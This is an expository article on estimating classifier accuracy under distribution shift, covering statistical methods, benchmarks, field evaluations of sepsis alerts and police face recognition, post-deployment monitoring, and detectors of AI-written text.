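Suppose a test set for the wildlife classifier has 900 daylight and 100 night images, and the new site has the reverse shares. Each daylight image gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9, and each night image a weight of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. The 100 night images now account for nine-tenths of the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

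n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = (900 × 1/9 + 100 × 9)² / (900 × 1/81 + 100 × 81) = 1,000² / 8,111 ≈ 123

The weighted accuracy is 72.8%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the tester labelled 1,000 new images from the site instead, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

Lighting is easy to record, but the probability density of a photograph is unknown. Testers therefore often train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, an old input that it gives a 75% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If old and new inputs differ so much that a few old ones appear 99.9% likely to be new, those inputs each get a weight of 999 and largely determine the accuracy estimate.

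### Two explanations for the same inputs

In the earlier pneumonia example, 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of other patients cough. In August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, about 10.1% of all patients cough. Suppose the share of patients who cough rises to 13.5% in January.

One explanation is covariate shift. Perhaps a cold is going round, and the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia is still 0.8%. Then about 0.13% of patients have pneumonia. The other explanation is label shift, in which pneumonia has become more common. Solving 0.80q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.135 gives a prevalence q of 5%. A classifier that answers "no pneumonia" for everyone is wrong about 0.13% of patients under the first explanation and 5% under the second. Both explanations fit August's records and January's coughs, so we cannot tell from them which error rate is right.

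Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that if a classifier could be any function, the labelled training data and the new inputs determine its accuracy only when the assumptions about the shift allow a single relation between input and label. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier. No method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

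Outdated labels, as with the hazy X-ray pattern, are the clearest case. The images and the classifier's answers stay the same, so a method that uses only those will estimate the same accuracy as before.

### Average thresholded confidence

Most classifiers assign a probability to each class, and the highest of these is the classifier's confidence in its answer. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new inputs, but this is often far too high because networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead:

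1. Calculate the confidence for each labelled case in the old validation data.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier got 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, 100 cases should fall below the threshold.
3. Calculate the confidence for each new, unlabelled case.
4. Use the share of new cases below the threshold as the estimated error rate. If 250 of 1,000 fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

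Some answers below ATC's threshold are right and some above it are wrong. These two numbers are equal on the old data, so they cancel out in the accuracy estimate. ATC relies on them also cancelling out on the new data.

On newly collected versions of ImageNet, the best form of ATC misestimated accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On satellite images from later years and other regions, the errors were 2.7 and 12.8 points. For both methods, the researchers first calibrated the confidences on the old data, adjusting them to match how often the answers were right.

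ATC's estimates were much less accurate when a familiar class contained unfamiliar kinds of object. On 17 broad classes of living things, its estimates were off by an average of 4.2 points when the new images showed the same kinds of animal as the training data, and 11.4 points when they showed other kinds. On 26 classes of non-living things, the average errors were 10.3 and 18.3 points, respectively.

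Garg and colleagues also analyzed ATC mathematically, using a simple classifier that relies on one genuine feature and one shortcut. ATC estimated accuracy correctly when the shortcut became less reliable, but it could overestimate accuracy when the new data lacked the cases where the genuine feature was clearest.

### Agreement between classifiers

Across classifiers, accuracy on a shifted test set is often linearly related to accuracy on the standard one, but fitting that line requires labels from both sets. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) estimated the line without labels from the shifted set by measuring agreement, the share of inputs on which two classifiers give the same answer. When accuracy followed a line on the probit scale, agreement between pairs of neural networks did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. For other types of classifier, such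 as random forests, the two lines did not match.

The simpler version of their method has five steps:

1. Collect several neural networks trained for the same task. Copies saved at different stages of one training run can be enough.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair on the old data and on the new data.
3. Convert both figures to the probit scale and fit a straight line through the pairs.
4. Check how closely the pairs follow the line. If they are widely scattered, do not trust the estimate.
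5. Use the line to convert each network's known accuracy on the old data into an estimate for the new data.

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit value of 0.713, so its predicted probit value on ImageNetV2 is 0.972 × 0.713 − 0.274 = 0.419, which corresponds to 66.2% accuracy. ResNet-101 and the largest CLIP model both have 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, but this prediction is about 2 points too high for ResNet-101 and 4 points too low for the CLIP model. A second version of the method therefore also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data.

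The table compares this second version with ATC. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over many networks, and R² measures how closely agreement follows a line.

| New data | R² of agreement line | Error of agreement method | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with added fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
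| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The fourth step would have warned a tester about both bad cases. This check is the method's main advantage over ATC, which gives no such warning. But the link between the two lines is an observation from benchmarks, and Garg and colleagues' proof applies here too. If all the networks learned the same shortcut, they may agree on wrong answers.

### ODP-Bench

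Developers of these methods had mostly tested them on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, including many with artificial corruptions. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models once by a method's predictions and once by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and a negative correlation means the method tends to rank worse models higher. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

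| Dataset | Change | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Camera | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA, hair colour | Worst group only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
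| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Worst group only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods worked on artificial corruptions, but their results on natural shifts were much more mixed. NICO++ is an exception among the natural shifts. Yu and colleagues think this may be because changing a photograph's background rarely changes the relation between image and label.

The results were worst on datasets where a shortcut fails. In CelebA's training data, most blond people are women, so models tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond, and ATC counts these errors as correct. Yu and colleagues checked this explanation by testing five of the methods on one class at a time in a collection of photographs and artworks, where the subsets had no strong shortcut. Average correlations there were between 0.64 and 0.79.

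The one method that worked on CheXpert reached only 0.27 on iWildCam, so a tester without labels cannot simply pick the method that did best on another dataset. A correct ranking is also a weaker result than a correct estimate. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points can still rank the models perfectly, which is enough for choosing a model but not for deciding whether it is safe to use.

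### Tests that can abstain

A method can decline to give an answer when the evidence is weak. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive". The developer decides how large a fall in accuracy is acceptable. A regression fitted to separate labelled data estimates the probability that each answer is right, using 12 signals such as the classifier's confidence and the gap between its top two classes. The filter compares the average probability on the old test data with the average on the customer's data using a one-sided Welch's t-test. It returns "suitable" only if the test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than the acceptable amount.

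Pouget and colleagues tested the filter with the acceptable fall in accuracy set to zero. On shifted satellite images, it wrongly returned "suitable" in 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. On images of cells from new laboratory batches, the rate was 3.1%, though this estimate is very uncertain. In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. These experiments are far from independent, because they reuse 46 sets of customer data and three classifiers that differ only in the random seed used in training.

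The 5% limit on wrong approvals holds only if the estimated probabilities are equally reliable on both datasets, or if the developer corrects for the difference. Suppose the acceptable fall in accuracy is 5 points, and the regression overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the test data and by 4 points on the customer's data. The developer should then accept an estimated fall of at most 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 points. Measuring these errors requires some labelled data from the customer. Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift and state that it does not address other kinds of shift, such as label shift.

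*ShiftBench* (2026) evaluates methods that decide, for each cohort (group of cases), whether to certify that a classifier's positive predictive value is high enough under covariate shift or to abstain. Positive predictive value is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right. The protocol limits the chance of even one false certification across all the cohorts. Tests of nine methods on 38 datasets included 19,600 trials in which the true value was exactly at the required minimum, where false certifications are most likely. The methods made no false certifications in these trials. A test that used its full 5% error allowance would have made about 980, so the methods may abstain more often than necessary.

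*ShiftBench* also warns that using the lower bound from weighted conformal prediction directly to test the positive predictive value may certify too many cohorts. The method gives a range of plausible answers for each input and adjusts for covariate shift, but its guarantee is about individual predictions and does not automatically apply to an average over a group.

### Adding a few labels

Labelling a small random sample of cases from the new conditions lets evaluators estimate accuracy directly, whatever kind of shift has occurred. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines such a sample with a much larger set of unlabelled cases to get a more precise estimate.

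For accuracy, let rᵢ be 1 if the classifier is right on labelled case i and 0 otherwise, and let s be a predicted probability that it is right. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases, the estimate is

Â = (1/N) Σ sⱼ − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − rᵢ)

The first sum covers the unlabelled cases and the second covers the labelled ones. The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, measures how far the predictions are from the truth on average and subtracts the difference. The 95% interval is

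Â ± 1.96 × √(σ²₍ₛ₋ᵣ₎ / n + σ²ₛ / N)

where σ²₍ₛ₋ᵣ₎ is the variance of the prediction errors and σ²ₛ the variance of the predictions.

Suppose the predictions average 85% on 10,000 unlabelled cases and 86% on the 200 labelled ones, where the true accuracy is 80%. The predictions are 6 points too high on the labelled cases, so the estimate is 85 − 6 = 79%. If the variances of the predictions and of their errors are both 0.08, the standard error is 2.0 points, about what 400 labelled cases would give on their own. The interval is valid even if the predictions are poor, because the labelled sample corrects them, but it can then be wider than an interval from the labelled cases alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the predictions.

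The true positive rate is harder to estimate because its denominator, the number of positive cases, is also unknown in the unlabelled data. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the method to true and false positive rates and AUC. Their estimate is

θ̂ = θ̂_labelled + ω × (θ̂_predicted, all cases − θ̂_predicted, labelled cases)

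θ̂_labelled is the rate from the true labels. The other two terms are the same rate from predicted labels, first on all the cases and then on the labelled ones. In large samples, the best choice of ω keeps the variance no higher than with the labelled cases alone. In simulations with 1,000 labelled cases, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

The classifier under test can supply the predicted labels itself, so no second model is needed. This works for true and false positive rates and AUC, but not for mean squared error, because the classifier's predictions have no error when compared with themselves and the correction is always zero.

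Zou and colleagues also cover labelled samples that are not simple random samples. For example, a social media company might label more comments from popular accounts. If an account's comments each have a 20% chance of being labelled, each labelled one counts as 1 / 0.20 = 5 comments. The company must know or estimate these probabilities, and every kind of comment must have some chance of being labelled.

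### Selective labels

Sometimes an earlier decision determines which labels exist. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a hospital knows a test result only if a doctor ordered the test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A classifier that looks accurate on approved borrowers may still judge rejected applicants poorly.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate performance when only selected cases are labeled and the new population differs from the old one. In its simplest form, their approach multiplies two weights. Suppose patients over 80 are twice as common in the new hospital as in the old one, where doctors ordered the test for a quarter of patients over 80. Each tested patient over 80 has a weight of 2 × (1 / 0.25) = 8.

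Multiplying weights can make the result very unstable, so Ulichney and Coston add a model μ(x) that predicts the classifier's loss for each kind of patient:

estimated loss = average of μ(x) over new patients + average of w(x) × [D / π(x)] × (L − μ(x)) over old patients

D is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise, π(x) is the probability of having it, and L is the classifier's loss. As in prediction-powered inference, the first term is an average prediction and the second corrects it using labelled cases. However, these labelled cases come from the old hospital, so the method needs more assumptions:

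- The decision to test depends only on recorded features, apart from chance.
- The relation between features and outcome is the same in both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient in the old hospital had some chance of being tested.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common in the new hospital than in the old one.

The data cannot confirm the first two. A doctor may order a test because a patient looks unwell, even if nothing in the record shows it. In simulations, every estimator that Ulichney and Coston compared became more biased as this kind of hidden factor grew stronger.

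They also tested the method on intensive-care records from several US hospitals. In one experiment, they kept the real patients but simulated the outcomes and the testing, so they knew the true loss. Their estimator had the least bias in all three hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training hospital. Its advantage in total error, which includes random variation, was less consistent. A method that corrected only for covariate shift did about as well in one hospital, as did a method that corrected only for selective labels in another.

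They then used real laboratory results. For a blood marker of heart failure, the uncorrected error rate from the training hospital was well below their corrected estimate for two of the other hospitals. The true figure is unknown because many patients never had the test, so the difference shows that the correction can matter, but not that the corrected figure is right. A hospital could check it by testing a small random sample of the patients doctors would not normally test.

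### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Once testers have some labels from the new conditions, they can investigate why accuracy fell. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes the standard way to split the change in loss into two parts. The covariate part is the change that would occur if only the mix of inputs changed. The rest comes from concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

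Suppose the wildlife classifier moves to the site with 90% night images, where experts also label two similar nocturnal species differently. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 60% on night images and from 95.2% to 63.8% overall. Changing the image mix first lowers overall accuracy to 72.8%, so covariate shift accounts for 22.4 points and concept shift for 9.0. Changing the labels first lowers it only to 94.2%, because few of the old images were taken at night. Concept shift then accounts for 1.0 point and covariate shift for 30.4. Both splits are correct, so a tester who reports one should state the order of the changes.

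Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing the old and new labels on a shared distribution of inputs. It gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

In the example, the shared distribution is half day and half night. The fall then has three parts:

| Step | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall (points) |
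|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix to shared mix, old labels | 95.2% | 84.0% | 11.2 |
| Old labels to new labels, shared mix | 84.0% | 79.0% | 5.0 |
| Shared mix to new mix, new labels | 79.0% | 63.8% | 15.2 |

The first and third parts are due to covariate shift, and the second is due to concept shift. Other definitions of the shared distribution would give different figures, but Cai and colleagues found that their overall conclusions changed little.

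The split is undefined for inputs that occur in only one of the datasets. If the new site adds a thermal camera, the old data contain no thermal images with which to compare the relation between image and label. Cai and colleagues' method counts any extra errors on these images in the third part, as covariate shift, but that is a convention.

Each part of the drop in accuracy suggests a different remedy. In one example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. If the first part is large, Maryland has more of the people whose employment the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, and retraining on reweighted data may help. If the second is large, similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, so the developer needs labels from Maryland or additional columns. If the third is large, much of the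 drop comes from groups that were rare in West Virginia, so the developer should survey those groups.

The split also depends on which columns the data contain. For example, if the income records from California and Puerto Rico include whether each person speaks English, any loss due to a different share of English speakers counts as covariate shift instead of concept shift.

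## Evidence from systems in use

A hospital can measure a classifier's accuracy on its own X-rays by labelling a sample of them. It has to put the system into use to learn how many patients the system will turn away because of a blurred image, and what doctors will do when it raises an alert. These outcomes can matter as much as the classifier's accuracy.

### Sepsis alerts and eye screening

Many US hospitals have used a model from the medical records company Epic to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They applied the same definition of sepsis to every stay, whether or not the model had raised an alert, so they could count the cases it missed. The model's AUC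 was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, examined how the model's performance depended on when it made its predictions. Its AUC was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the definition of sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors began to suspect sepsis, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. The model had apparently been relying on tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, so both studies describe an older version.

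Any model that uses health records can have this problem, because a record contains only what staff chose to measure. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions, when staff order tests in a different pattern. Removing information about which tests staff ordered, and when, made the models perform worse on weekend admissions. The best results came from a network that also learned to predict which tests staff would order next. The experiment used stored records from one database, so it doesn't show how doctors would respond to the predictions.

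Nurses in Thailand used a Google system to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the eye. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics. The system rejected images it could not grade reliably, which were 21% of the 1,838 images in the first six months. Many clinics could not darken the room enough for a good photograph. Nurses then had to try again or refer the patient to a specialist, sometimes for an image in which they could see nothing wrong. An accuracy figure that covers only the graded images leaves out these patients.

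### Volunteers in real crowds

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. According to *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew that NIST had rated their algorithm highly, but wanted to know how it performed on the street.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a test that the National Physical Laboratory ran for the police. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers joined the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each volunteer walked past the cameras several times, and staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge after each walk. The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 custody images of other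 people. The badge scans showed who had walked past and when, so the laboratory could count every missed match in about 4,000 walks.

The software had ranked the right person first every time on still photographs of the same volunteers. In the street video, at a threshold of 0.60, it recognised them on 89% of walks with relaxed face-detection settings and 85% with stricter ones. At 0.64, which the laboratory tried only with the stricter settings, it recognised them on 79% of walks.

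Crowding explains some of the misses. The software recognised volunteers on 91% of walks when up to 70 people a minute were coming towards the camera, and on 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, it recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people hid their faces. Most of the teenage volunteers came on that day, so their lower overall recognition rate may be due more to height and crowding than to age.

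In Cardiff, the temperature reached 33 °C and the cameras failed. Police installed a replacement without the usual adjustments, and its pictures showed smaller faces at worse angles. The recognition rate fell sharply. Months later, the laboratory brought it back to the earlier level on stored video by changing the face-detection settings. The police would have had the lower rate on the day without knowing it.

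The 89% rate is probably too high for real suspects. The volunteers had posed for good reference photographs around the time of the test, while a custody photograph may be years old. Staff had also asked them not to look down at their phones. Compression of the stored video, however, may have lowered the rate a little. The test included no police operators, so it couldn't measure how well they judge alerts.

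The National Physical Laboratory has since replayed the same video through another algorithm. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) also gives an overall rate of 89%, at the threshold used in some deployments, but the difficult days differed slightly. On 7 July, the first algorithm recognised 90% and the second 84%. A site's effect on accuracy therefore depends on the algorithm, and a force that changes supplier can't assume that the same locations will cause problems.

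### The London rail trial

In February 2026, British Transport Police began a trial of live face recognition at London railway stations. According to the force's FAQ, the trial used NEC's NeoFace software at a threshold of 0.64, with a watchlist drawn only from its own custody photographs. By September, the system had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of about £320,000. It had produced one false match and had not directly led to any arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

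The trial gives useful evidence about false positives. One false positive in 500,000 faces is consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 20 million and 1 in 90,000, which is very low even at the upper end. This result agrees with the laboratory's volunteer test, which had no false positives at 0.64.

The trial says much less about missed matches. No alert had led to a confirmed match by August, according to a police statement quoted by Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist walked past. Or perhaps some did, and the system missed them. If M people on the watchlist pass the cameras and the system recognises each with probability t, the chance of no true alerts is

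(1 − t)ᴹ

If the system detects 79% of the watchlisted people who pass, as in the volunteer test, the chance of no alerts is 21% when one passes and 4% when two do, so a lack of alerts would suggest that hardly anyone on the watchlist came by. If station lighting and camera angles reduced the detection rate to 10%, there would still be a 5% chance of no alerts when 28 passed. The police figures are not enough to distinguish between these cases.

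Officers at the stations arrested four people who were wanted by other forces. The watchlist included only people of interest to British Transport Police, so these four were not necessarily misses.

Results from elsewhere suggest that the watchlist matters a great deal. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists three deployments near Waterloo and London Bridge stations, also at a threshold of 0.64 but with about 18,000 entries on the watchlist. They produced 17 confirmed true alerts from about 55,000 faces, a rate that would give about 150 from 500,000. The cameras and crowds also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the watchlist.

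The number of true alerts is a poor measure of recognition, even within one police force. The Metropolitan Police scanned about 41,000 faces at Oxford Circus on one day in February and had 9 confirmed true alerts. Two weeks later, it scanned about the same number in Brixton and had 24. The register does not record missed matches, so the difference could be due to more people on the watchlist passing through Brixton or to the cameras having a better view there.

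To measure the recognition rate, police would need to send known people through the crowd. Estimating a rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 independent walks. Repeated walks by one person are not independent, so the standard error in the Corsight test was 0.9 points, compared with about 0.5 if all 3,988 walks had been independent. With similar repetition, the rail trial would need about 80 volunteers walking past ten times each. British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) mentions a "Blue Watchlist" for testing the system's performance, so the force may have run such a test, but its August statement gives no recognition rate.

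### When positives are rare

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the system recognises eight. The table shows what happens at three false positive rates. The first is the maximum that the College of Policing suggests for most deployments, according to the National Physical Laboratory. The second is Mansfield's estimate for the 2022 software at a threshold of 0.60 with 10,000 images on the watchlist.

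| False positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 17 | 8 | 68% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 8 | 11% |

In general, if π is the share of people who are on the watchlist, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are false is

(1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πt]

When π is much smaller than f, most alerts are false, however high t is. Developers often test classifiers on sets in which half the cases are positive. On such a set, about 1 in 800 alerts from a system with t = 80% and f = 1 in 1,000 would be false. In the crowd described above, 93% of the same system's alerts are false.

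In 2018, 98% of the alerts from the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software were false, according to The Independent's *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm*. In 2024–25, only 10 of the force's 2,077 alerts were false, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The system scanned more than three million faces that year, so about 1 face in 1,500 led to a true alert and 1 in 300,000 to a false one.

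The same false alerts can give two very different error rates, depending on whether they are divided by all faces scanned or by all alerts. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that police in Western Australia had nine incorrect alerts from 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial. The police put their error rate at 0.00065%, a calculation that a civil liberties group disputes. They also reported 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 people found for welfare checks. If these were 278 separate true alerts, about 3% of alerts were false. The rate per face describes the risk to a passer-by, while the rate per alert is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone.

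A short trial can only rule out high error rates. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that immigration officers at the Welsh port of Holyhead had no false alerts from about 7,500 faces. The 95% upper bound on the false alert rate is therefore about 3 / 7,500, or 1 in 2,500. That meets the trial's target of 1 in 1,000, but the trial was much too small to show a rate as low as London's.

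Small counts also make differences between groups hard to judge. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was 40% and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people only about 1% of the time. If the share was half, this would happen about 5% of the time. The volunteer test showed an imbalance in the same direction. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people with false positives were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks.

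### Cases that nobody checks

Officers check only the people whom the system flags. Similarly, hospitals often order a confirmatory test only after a positive result. Calculating accuracy from the checked cases alone causes verification bias.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease. A classifier flags 500 patients, including 60 who have it, and doctors test only those 500. They find 60 cases, all of which the classifier had flagged, so its true positive rate appears to be 100% when it is actually 60%.

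Doctors can fix this by also testing a random sample of the unflagged patients. If they test 1,000 of the 9,500 and find four cases, they can estimate that 4 × 9.5 = 38 cases were missed, which gives a true positive rate of 60 / 98, or 61%. The estimate is rough, because four cases in 1,000 is consistent with anywhere from about 10 to almost 100 missed cases, so the true positive rate could be as low as 38% or as high as 85%.

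Doctors can estimate the number of missed cases more precisely by testing more of the patients who scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 500 highest-scoring unflagged patients include 30 of the 40 missed cases. Testing all of them and a random 500 of the other 9,000 still takes 1,000 tests, but the standard error falls from about 18 missed cases to about 13. Each case found in the second group counts as 18, because doctors tested one in 18 of those patients. The estimators for selective labels can adjust for this uneven testing. The sample must include some low-scoring patients, or doctors can't use it to discover a kind of patient whom the classifier confidently gets wrong.

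Long follow-up can replace an audit. Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial screened more than 100,000 women for breast cancer and randomly assigned half of them to have AI help read their scans. They then counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include cancers that screening missed. The rates, published in 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that AI did not lead to many more missed cancers. Comparing only the cancers found at screening could not have shown this.

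Neither auditing nor follow-up works for a crowd. British Transport Police and the police in Western Australia delete the images of people who don't match the watchlist, which protects passers-by but leaves nothing to audit. Nobody could follow up half a million strangers to learn who they were. The practical alternative is to send volunteers through the crowd, since the police know their identities in advance.

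Arrest counts are not a substitute for measuring the share of people a system misses. Only 962 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,067 true alerts in 2024–25 led to an arrest. A correctly recognised person may be complying with a court order and need only a conversation. In Croydon, the force scanned almost half a million faces with fixed cameras and had one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. These figures are similar to the rail trial's, but the Croydon deployment led to more than 170 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The difference in arrests reveals much about how useful the two deployments were, but little about the share of people each system missed. The Metropolitan Police has not released its full evaluation.

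### Monitoring after release

A system that passes a field trial may still get worse later. NIST's March 2026 report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, describes a growing need to monitor AI in commercial and government use.

The easiest kind of monitoring looks for drift in the inputs, such as a change in the average brightness of images or the share of patients over 80. It needs no labels, so it can raise an alarm the same day. In Cardiff, a check on the size and angle of faces would have exposed the badly placed camera immediately.

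But an input monitor can raise an alarm when accuracy has barely changed. Suppose the share of night images in the wildlife example rises from 10% to 12%. With 100,000 images, the change is more than 20 standard errors, so almost any statistical test will detect it. The classifier is 28 points less accurate at night, so overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 × 28, or about 0.6 points. Conversely, an input monitor would raise no alarm if doctors changed the diagnosis for the hazy X-ray pattern.

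Detecting a loss of accuracy requires labeled cases. Suppose a hospital labels 200 random cases a month and accuracy has been 90%, so the standard error of each month's result is 2.1 percentage points. If the hospital investigates whenever a month's result is below 86.5%, it has about a 73% chance of detecting a fall to 85% in the first month. But it has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, and a 46% chance of at least one over a year. Waiting for a result three standard errors below 90% nearly eliminates false alarms, but reduces the chance of detecting the fall in a given month to about 29%. Adding up the shortfalls over several months detects a small, lasting fall sooner than judging each month separately.

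Some labels also arrive late. A cardholder may not report a fraudulent payment for weeks, and an interval cancer can take two years to appear. If labels take three months to arrive, the earliest warning from them comes after the system has made three more months of decisions. Input checks are most useful during this wait, when they can justify labeling some cases early.

Using the system can change the labels. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record will show a false alarm. The model may therefore appear worse when its alerts are more effective. A hospital can avoid this by introducing the alerts on randomly chosen wards first and comparing patients' outcomes with those on the other wards. It can also run the model before release and record the alerts without showing them to doctors, which gives a baseline that the alerts have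 not affected.

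## Tests of text classifiers on unfamiliar languages, lengths and sources

Universities and AI companies now use three kinds of text classifier around language models. Detectors of machine-written text estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Filters for harmful requests flag anything dangerous in what a user asks, and sometimes in what the model answers. Activation probes can also flag dangerous requests. They are small classifiers fitted to the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from each prompt. Running a probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

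Developers seldom have labelled examples of the text these classifiers will be used on. Users' conversations are private and real attacks are rare, so developers often have a language model write the training examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained their probes on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o. *CREST* (2025), a filter meant for 100 languages, was trained on data machine-translated into 13. For detectors of AI-written text, researchers usually take human text from a few public collections and have a few known models write about the same topics. Real traffic also includes other topics, very short and very long texts, and writing by people unlike those in the collections.

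### Detectors and non-native English

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. According to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the 91 TOEFL essays as AI-generated and almost none of the 88 American ones. Of the TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

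The two sets of essays also differ in topic, source and the writers' age. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that it found a significant gap only in texts shorter than its suggested minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, removed most of these differences by comparing two versions of each document, one written by a non-native speaker and the other edited by a native speaker at an editing service. About 105,000 of the 135,389 pairs date from 2018 to 2022, so people almost certainly wrote them. Editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The paper's tables give different sizes for these changes but the same directions. Whether more polished English makes a false positive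 more likely therefore depends on the detector.

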